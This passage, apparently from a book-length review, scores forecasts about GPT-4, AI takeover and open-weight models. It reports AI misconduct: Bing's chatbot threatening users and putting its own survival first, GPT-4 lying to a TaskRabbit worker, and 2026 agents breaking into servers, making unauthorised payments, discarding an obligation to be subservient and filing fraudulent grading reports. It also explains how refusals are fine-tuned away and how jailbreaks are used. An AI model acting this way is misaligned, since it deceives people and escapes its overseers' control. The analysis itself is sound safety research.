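Some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing to a limited group of testers. In March the company revealed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. Testers soon published conversations in which the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted or threatened them. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published its hidden instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

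In his article of 16 February, Roose worried that the technology would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, and might "eventually grow capable of carrying out its own dangerous acts". The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected similar conversations in a post titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*.

Microsoft blamed long conversations for confusing the model, and on 17 February it limited each conversation to five exchanges. Far fewer strange conversations appeared after that. This was not loss of control, because Microsoft could curb the behaviour within days of noticing it. The chatbot could only write text and search the web, so it had no means of carrying out its threats. But Microsoft had released a model to the public without foreseeing how it would behave, while OpenAI was still working on GPT-4's safeguards.

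### The system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model, was far more detailed than the short list of limitations that had accompanied ChatGPT. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts from August 2022 onwards, in fields such as cybersecurity, law, healthcare and nuclear risk. They tried an early version with few safeguards as well as versions closer to the final one. (The experts also tested GPT-4 on biological weapons, which a later section covers.)

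OpenAI reported that GPT-4's hacking abilities were "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models. The security experts found that it could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was bad at writing programs to exploit them. It also invented facts and could take in only a limited amount of text at once. But OpenAI expected GPT-4 to make some steps of an attack cheaper, such as writing a phishing email once the attacker had researched the target.

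Later tests contradicted the comparison with earlier models. In February 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois connected GPT-4 to tools and had it attack 15 practice websites with known types of weakness. It succeeded on 11 of them within five attempts each, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, succeeded on one. In April they gave both models public descriptions of 15 real software flaws. GPT-4 exploited 13 and GPT-3.5 none, though GPT-4 exploited only one without the descriptions. The samples are small, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4 since its launch, but the difference between the models is still large. The launch testers probably saw less of it because their findings mostly describe GPT-4 giving advice, without tools to act on it.

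Jack Clark had warned of this kind of surprise. On 22 March 2023, in a passage that Willison recorded, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of GPT-4's abilities, and that the full range of possible misuses was therefore unknown too. He expected people to discover the abilities over the coming years.

OpenAI has since reached the opposite conclusion about a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates it "Critical" for hacking, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

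The card also warned about overreliance, meaning that users trust a model too much and miss its mistakes. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding one kind of invented fact. OpenAI noted that this improvement could make the remaining errors more dangerous, because people who find a model accurate on familiar subjects may stop checking it on unfamiliar ones. It also expected dependence on the model to make it harder for people to learn new skills.

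An experiment with GPT-4 soon supported the first part. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic business tasks, including one designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved that task, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 because it helped them work faster and better on other tasks. The Turkish school experiment from the previous section, in which students with a GPT-4 chatbot later did worse on an exam, supports the second part.

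Flattery received much less attention. A footnote in the card says that models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer and that this "can worsen with scale". In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in all five chatbots they tested, including GPT-4. The footnote treats flattery as a kind of bias and does not mention how a flattering chatbot might harm a distressed user, although the card elsewhere advises developers to consider how a model's "perceived personality" affects people.

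OpenAI gave a possible reason for gaps of this kind. Its testers were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it wrote that how it recruited them probably favoured the risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The card has no heading for emotional reliance, and OpenAI's system cards did not get one until GPT-4o in 2024. This omission is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody repeated the exercise with school counsellors or lonely teenagers.

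GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI called its safeguards "limited" and "brittle in some cases". Europol's specialists confirmed this within two weeks, when they found that every misuse they had identified in ChatGPT still worked on GPT-4.

Before the argument over a pause began, OpenAI wrote in the card that it worried releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between developers and lower safety standards. It hired forecasters with good track records to estimate how different launch plans would affect that race. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI, which had already spent six months on safety work, released the model without the further delay.

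### Whether GPT-4 could copy itself

OpenAI also asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, to test whether GPT-4 could keep itself running on its own. A model that could earn money, rent computers and run copies of itself on them would be hard to shut down. OpenAI argued that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help a system reach most goals it might have, so its worry did not depend on the model having a survival instinct.

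ARC wrote a simple program that let GPT-4 run code, reason in writing and hand jobs to copies of itself. It then considered whether this program, starting with a little money on a rented computer, could make more money, set up copies and become harder to stop. ARC tested separate pieces of that problem, including:

- setting up another language model on a new server
- making a sensible plan that identified the weak points in its own situation
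- sending a phishing message to a particular person
- hiring people online for small jobs

The card's most famous example comes from the hiring task. GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 could deceive people on its own initiative. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later explained that the testers had let people help the model when it got stuck on something that seemed trivial, to explore abilities just beyond its reach. The example shows that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie in the middle of a task, but not that it could have done the whole task alone.

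ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the overall task, and the card concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources. But ARC had not tested the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in more text. ARC also could not give GPT-4 extra training for the task, as a determined user of stolen weights could. The card stated that a reliable judgment would require both testing the final version and giving it this training. Some outside readers thought these gaps badly weakened the test, and a few objected that the test itself would have been dangerous if GPT-4 had been capable.

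ARC's testing team, which became the separate organisation METR, returned to the question in December 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks relevant to surviving without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. This supports the card's conclusion about GPT-4, but Kinniment and colleagues did not think their tests could rule out the next generation of models copying themselves.

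### The pause letter and the statements that followed

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

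The letter phrased its gravest concerns as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" These were calls for caution rather than predictions. But the letter also stated that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the newest systems. That claim can be checked because it was about models that existed in 2023.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME article of 29 March he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by military strikes on data centers if necessary. He argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about human life, and that a much more intelligent system that did not care would use the Earth's resources for its own ends. If anyone built such a system under present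 conditions, he expected "literally everyone on Earth" to die. He gave no date, and his prediction applies only once someone has built a superhuman AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's language models, left Google in May to speak freely about the risks. He had once thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". One reason was that identical copies of a digital system can share what they learn. If 10,000 copies each study something different, every copy can soon know all of it, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. Hinton was estimating when such AI would arrive, not whether it would cause a disaster.

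On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give the danger that AI could wipe out humanity the same priority as nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 people signed it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were among them. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50% could sign it.

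| Statement | What it asked for | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing, though it made a claim about existing systems |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | An indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs | Human extinction, if anyone builds superhuman AI under present conditions |
| Hinton, May 2023 | More work on controlling AI | AI more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years |
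| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | Nothing |

### The sceptics' replies

Some critics of the letter thought it drew attention to the wrong dangers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose study of election deepfakes appeared in an earlier section, thought careless reliance on inaccurate tools was more likely to harm people than organised disinformation. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper wanted regulators to concentrate on harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Both groups could be right even if loss of control was possible, because serious present harms deserve attention whatever happens later.

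Yann LeCun of Meta rejected the warnings. He responded to the extinction statement that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe until researchers had a basic design for "even dog-level AI". In June he told journalists in Paris that AI would surpass human intelligence, but only after many years, and that people could simply decline to build a system they found unsafe.

LeCun had a technical reason for thinking that models like GPT-4 would not get there. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In slides for a debate at New York University on 24 March 2023, he supposed that each token had a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then

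(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun thought this could not be fixed without a major redesign. If he was right, no such model could work alone for long, which would make loss of control unlikely.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula wrongly assumes that every error is permanent. A model can notice a mistake and correct it, especially if it can run its code and see an error message. Models that still write one token at a time now produce long chains of correct reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

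LeCun also disagreed with the warnings about motives. He called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". People want to dominate others because they evolved as social animals, he argued, and engineers need not build that desire into a machine. This doesn't answer the argument in OpenAI's system card, where a system seeks resources because they help with some other goal. The two views predict different behaviour. If LeCun is right, an AI given an ordinary task should not take things without permission unless someone has given it a reason to want power.

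### Tests of autonomy since GPT-4

METR has measured the length of tasks that models can complete by themselves, based on how long a skilled person needs for the same task. In March 2025 it estimated that GPT-4 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about five minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had the same success rate on tasks that take just under an hour. Most of the tasks involved software, and they were tidier than real work, so the trend is more reliable than the exact times.

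The UK's AI Security Institute tested self-copying more directly in April 2025. *RepliBench*, by Sid Black and colleagues, split the problem into 20 types of task, such as obtaining computing power and running persistently on a new machine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time on each independent attempt has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves, though they could do many of the tasks involved.

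The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, before that summer's incidents, reached a similar conclusion. According to ABC7 San Francisco's summary, AI systems showed early signs of some of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a dangerous level.

### Misbehaving agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps without waiting for instructions. Anthropic then disclosed intrusions by three of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, and Meta reported a similar case in August. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says that the companies mostly blamed operational mistakes, which had given the agents internet access, and very hard tasks, which had led them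 to cheat. ABC7 San Francisco adds that people had switched off some safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

In September OpenAI began publishing reports on a wider set of incidents. The first six included an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to the headline of Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By mid-October the total was 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes several:

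- In June a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.
- Also in June, a model made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet.
- In October a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings.

In the first two cases, the models' written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical or permitted, but they took it anyway. Both were trying to finish tasks that people had given them. This supports OpenAI's 2023 argument that a system may take resources because they are useful for some other purpose. It is weaker evidence for the fear of a takeover, since none of these agents is known to have sought lasting power. In September, Bengio offered another explanation, that earlier training had rewarded cheating whenever the automated grader failed to detect it.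 Both explanations could be true, because a model rewarded for finishing tasks by any means will learn to take whatever helps.

These incidents only partly match the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against their operators' wishes, but OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. It often didn't know. Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It learned of the payment from the cryptocurrency wallet in September. The delay is more worrying than the harm, which seems to have been modest, because an operator can't stop something it hasn't noticed.

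The published cases also don't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI has not said how many test runs there were in total, and the cluster in May and June may partly reflect where its investigators looked. On self-copying, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) records that no agent left OpenAI's network. But an AI system wrote that entry in July, and the companies later admitted that the incidents had gone further than they first reported.

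### The training pauses

More than three years after the pause letter, OpenAI stopped some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Anthropic also temporarily paused some training (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

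OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These pauses were far shorter than the six months the letter had requested, and each company decided on its own to pause after something had gone wrong. They show that developers could still stop in 2026, but not that a pause was needed in 2023, when GPT-4 could barely manage five-minute tasks. They also count against LeCun's expectation that developers would not build an unsafe system, because OpenAI found the problem only after it had built and tested one.

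### Forecasts still open

Several people's forecasts about powerful AI have not yet reached their deadlines. According to ABC7 San Francisco, Amodei warned on 12 September 2026 that if companies did not spend more time on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months. He was predicting an ability, so he could be right even if no swarm ever attempts a takeover.

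Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in 2026 but says he speaks as a private citizen. On 9 November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to exploit the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

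A week later, in an interview published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance that the current pace would lead within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. He put the risk of a takeover within three years near 50%, again on the condition that laboratories take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

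| Forecast | Who | Made | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more intelligent than people | Hinton | May 2023 | Between May 2028 and May 2043 | None |
| Superintelligence could arrive "this decade" | OpenAI | July 2023 | End of the decade | None |
| A swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet | Amodei | September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Companies do not spend more time on safeguards |
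| Superintelligence, about a 1 in 3 chance | Christiano | November 2026 | November 2027 | Development does not slow |
| AI takeover, nearer 10% than 1% | Christiano | November 2026 | November 2027 | None |
| AI takeover, near 50% | Christiano | November 2026 | November 2029 | Laboratories take no proactive steps |

Some of these forecasts will be hard to judge even when their deadlines arrive. Christiano's 10% estimate for a takeover by November 2027 implied a 90% chance of no takeover, and a sceptic's 1% estimate would have implied 99%. If no takeover happens, someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should favour the sceptic only slightly, by about 52% to 48%. The three-year forecast is more informative because it is further from what a sceptic expects, but it applies only if the laboratories do not take strong precautions. More pauses like those of August and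 September would make it unclear whether that condition had been met.

Other people who follow the field would give very different numbers. ABC7 San Francisco found no consensus on how likely an AI catastrophe is or when one might happen. Hinton, speaking at the same lectures as Christiano, said that superintelligence was closer than expected, but the range he gave in 2023 does not begin for more than another year.

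### Scores

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so undated claims are first scored as of March 2025, including general claims about AI that people made in response to the model. The extinction statement and the letter's questions are not scored because they contain no forecast.

| Claim | Who said it | Date | First score | Score today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such technology may eventually carry out dangerous acts of its own | Roose | February 2023 | Not borne out so far | Borne out | Intrusions by much stronger models in 2026 |
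| GPT-4's hacking ability is not vastly superior to earlier models' | OpenAI | March 2023 | Contradicted | Contradicted | Fang and colleagues: GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws, GPT-3.5 none |
| GPT-4 lowers the cost of some steps in an attack | OpenAI | March 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Phishing experiments with OpenAI's models |
| Users will trust GPT-4 too much and miss its errors | OpenAI | March 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with consultants |
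| Dependence on the model may hinder new skills | OpenAI | March 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Turkish school experiment |
| Models tend to repeat the user's preferred answer | OpenAI | March 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Sharma and colleagues; the GPT-4o update |
| The choice of testers influenced which risks they found | OpenAI | March 2023 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Nobody repeated the exercise with different testers |
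| GPT-4's safeguards are brittle | OpenAI | March 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Europol's tests |
| GPT-4 is probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources | OpenAI, from ARC's tests | March 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Kinniment and colleagues; GPT-4 managed only short tasks |
| Nobody knows the full extent of GPT-4's abilities | Clark | March 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Hacking results of 2024 |
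| Nobody can reliably control the newest systems | Pause letter | March 2023 | Borne out | Borne out | Bing's chatbot; Europol's tests of GPT-4 |
| Errors accumulate, so these models cannot give long correct answers without a redesign | LeCun | March 2023 | Contradicted | Contradicted | Tasks of nearly an hour by March 2025; mathematical proofs in 2026 |
| Superhuman AI built under present conditions will kill everyone | Yudkowsky | March 2023 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Nobody has built one |
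| AI will be more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years | Hinton | May 2023 | Due by May 2043 | Not borne out so far | The range begins in May 2028 |
| AI more intelligent than people is many years away | LeCun | June 2023 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | "Many years" sets no date |

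## The Llama leak of 2023 and later open-weight models

On 24 February 2023, less than three weeks before GPT-4 came out, Meta announced Llama, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights only to researchers, reviewed each application separately, and prohibited commercial use in the licence. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and anyone could then download them.

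GPT-3 and ChatGPT had stayed on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could ban people who misused them, but nobody could ban Llama's users after it leaked. If company controls had been holding back propagandists and criminals, misuse should have increased after the leak.

### Why a leak is permanent

The 4chan user shared Llama as a torrent. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to others, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta had the code-sharing site GitHub take down one user's copy. It could not delete copies on private computers.

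The developer of a hosted chatbot usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters the text going in and out, and bans abusive accounts. The filters and bans don't apply to someone who downloads the weights. The refusals are part of the weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. In October 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned the largest chat version of Llama 2, Meta's next release, in this way with one graphics processor and less than $200. It then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing refusals from a leading open-weight model of 2026 at a few thousand dollars.

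Meta had not trained the original Llama to hold a conversation or to refuse anything, so it hardly needed this treatment. In The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, said computing power would be the "number one constraint", since most people couldn't run the largest version at all. She was right about that version, but programmers soon got smaller ones running on laptops, as Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* describes.

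### The warnings of spring 2023

After the leak, Ladish, a security researcher, wrote on Twitter, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Jack Clark of Anthropic was concerned about abilities nobody had found yet, and wrote that each widely distributed model meant "rolling the dice" on someone discovering a dangerous feature, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta was in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to ordinary people but open to every malicious one.

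On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They feared spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, and found it "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting Llama. They wrote that ChatGPT refused a request to write a note posing as a son who needed money to get out of trouble, while Llama wrote it. They also criticised Meta for apparently releasing Llama without any meaningful risk assessment.

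The senators had little evidence of misuse. For Llama, they cited Tinder profiles and automated chats with Tinder matches. Some of their more serious examples, such as malware and financial fraud, involved ChatGPT, which was closed. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses, but experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

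### Narayanan and Kapoor's bottleneck argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the warnings within days, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. They noted that GPT-J, an open-weight model only slightly less capable than LLaMA, had been available for years. Apart from one research study, they knew of no documented malicious use of such models. They doubted that malicious use was going unnoticed, because reporters had found plenty of misuse that was not malicious, such as students using models to write essays and machine-written stories overwhelming a science fiction magazine.

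To explain the absence, they drew on the philosopher Seth Lazar's suggestion that the cost of producing lies is not what limits influence operations. A propagandist with a thousand free articles still needs people to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought spam might work the same way. A spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for a scheme, and better writing does not help with that. Some spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply.

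They admitted they could be wrong and proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious use remained "conspicuously absent in the next few months". A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reasonably objected that the most dangerous operations would be those nobody detected. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* accepted that disinformation had long been easy to write, but warned that AI might also change how it spreads.

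Narayanan and Kapoor's one exception to their reassurance was personalised conversation, which can persuade people far better than a single message. They thought it was probably the biggest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation.

### The marginal risk framework

A year after the leak, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the two sides kept failing to address each other's arguments because each had examined only part of the problem. The paper's 25 authors included Narayanan, Lazar, Biderman and Joelle Pineau, who had defended Meta's release policy as managing director of its AI research, so sceptics and people with a stake in open models were well represented.

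The paper divides an analysis of misuse into six steps. Here they are applied to Ladish's forecast, using what people knew in 2023.

| Step | Question | Personalised phishing with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Fraudsters would write emails tailored to each victim, in bulk |
| Existing risk | How common is the harm without open-weight models? | Very common, with about 300,000 US complaints in 2022 |
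| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Spam filters, staff training and fraud laws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What does the open-weight model add? | It writes messages that ChatGPT refuses to write, and no company can ban the user |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Partly, since filters can catch AI emails as well as human ones |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What has to be true for the harm to follow? | Fraudsters can run Llama, and writing is what holds them back |

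The forecast is weakest at the fourth step. Europol's specialists could get round ChatGPT's refusals, and ChatGPT wrote much better than Llama. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* gives Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on four benchmarks, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fraudster in 2023 would probably have done better with ChatGPT, unless OpenAI kept closing his accounts.

The last step shows what Ladish and the two sceptics disagreed about. If fraudsters mostly need to find gullible people, better emails don't help them much. But personalised phishing was slow to write by hand, and Heiding and colleagues later found that it works much better than ordinary spam. The bottleneck argument is therefore less convincing for targeted fraud than for propaganda.

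Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The study of targeted phishing, for example, left out existing defences and evidence of marginal risk. An incomplete study may still be right, but it does not by itself show that open-weight models add risk. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little to the risk of criminals automatically finding software flaws, because hackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found that the models added considerably to the risk of people making sexual images of real people without their consent.

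The framework's designers acknowledged that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover harms that nobody has thought of. Few testers have adopted it consistently. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) criticized most evaluations for still not comparing models systematically with existing tools.

### Criminal chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor's test was whether reports of malicious use would appear. One did in July 2023, four months after the leak, when the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on criminal forums as free of ethical limits. SlashNext had it write a persuasive email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice. But WormGPT's seller said he had built it on GPT-J, which had been public since 2021, so he had not needed Llama.

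Researchers at Indiana University then studied 212 malicious services based on language models. They found that the services used eight models, including OpenAI's closed models and uncensored versions of Llama. They also collected 182 prompts that the services used to get round closed models' safeguards. The senators were right that criminals would adopt Llama, but many criminals used closed models too. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold under the WormGPT name. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI.

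Spam has changed a great deal, but nobody knows how much open-weight models contributed. The security company Barracuda, working with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam it caught in April 2025. Detectors can identify AI-written emails, but not whether the model that wrote them had public weights. The estimate also covers all spam, not just the personalised messages Ladish had predicted.

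The most serious known crime involving open-weight models came in autumn 2026, when hackers broke into South Korean financial companies and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. At least seven institutions were affected, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike said the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automates break-ins. The attacker combined it with two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and with the closed model Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Because the attacker used both open and closed models, it is hard to say whether the attack depended on open weights. A ban by one company does little to stop an attacker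 who can use several models.

### Military use

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. The senators had not mentioned foreign armies in their letter. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce the ban.

A closed American model would have been a poor substitute, because OpenAI doesn't offer its products in China and an army would not want to send secret documents to a foreign company's computers. Kapoor and colleagues count the ability to run a model locally as a benefit for hospitals and banks, but it is just as useful to an intelligence service.

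It is less clear that ChatBIT gave China's military anything important. The researchers had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small number for such a model, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put it into service. By then Chinese companies were publishing strong open-weight models. Llama may have saved the researchers some time, but they would soon have had another model to use if Meta had withheld it.

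### Abusive sexual content

Open weights have made the clearest difference in sexual imagery. Kapoor and colleagues note that users could adapt open image generators to depict particular people, that some of these generators ran on an ordinary phone, and that their safeguards were easy to remove. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, found that offenders mainly used open image software.

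These are image generators, so they provide little evidence about the danger of Llama. For text, the security company UpGuard reported in 2025 that misconfigured servers running open-weight language models were leaking sexual role-play, some of it about children. UpGuard found the servers because of the misconfiguration, so more such use probably remains hidden.

A closed system can also produce abusive images if its owner allows it. In January 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children on a large scale. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry. It could do this because Grok ran on the company's own computers, but nobody can restrict copies of an image generator that people have already downloaded.

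### DeepSeek R1 and the limits of refusal tests

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price, and security companies quickly tested it. Cisco gave it 50 harmful requests and reported that it blocked none of them.

R1's 100% failure rate attracted attention, but some of the other models Cisco tested did almost as badly. Llama 3.1 failed 96% of the time and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o failed 86%, while the best closed model, OpenAI's o1-preview, failed 26%. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a newer version of R1 with a common trick for getting round safeguards. The model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

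A determined user can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so its danger depends more on how much it can help once they are gone. In February 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said DeepSeek's R1 had done worse than almost any other model in Anthropic's test of whether models would give out information about biological weapons, but he did not think current DeepSeek models were "literally dangerous". He thought later ones might be. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that better reasoning makes misuse of a poorly guarded model more practical, so a comparison made at release does not show how much harm can follow.

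### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first major language models with published weights since GPT-2. Before the release, it tried to find out what a skilled attacker could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at hacking and biology. For hacking, they had it practise on security contests in which players break into test systems.

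Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but did not substantially advance their capabilities overall. Unlike Cisco's test of R1, this comparison directly addressed marginal risk.

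The result depends on how well OpenAI imitated an attacker, and training methods have improved since. But independent scores for general ability are consistent with it. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, the larger gpt-oss model scores about 141, compared with 147 for o3 and 146 for an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published 11 days earlier. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

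Later that month the security company ESET said it had found ransomware that used the smaller gpt-oss model to write its own attack code. The program turned out to be a prototype from researchers at New York University, so it showed that criminals could build such ransomware but not that any had done so.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

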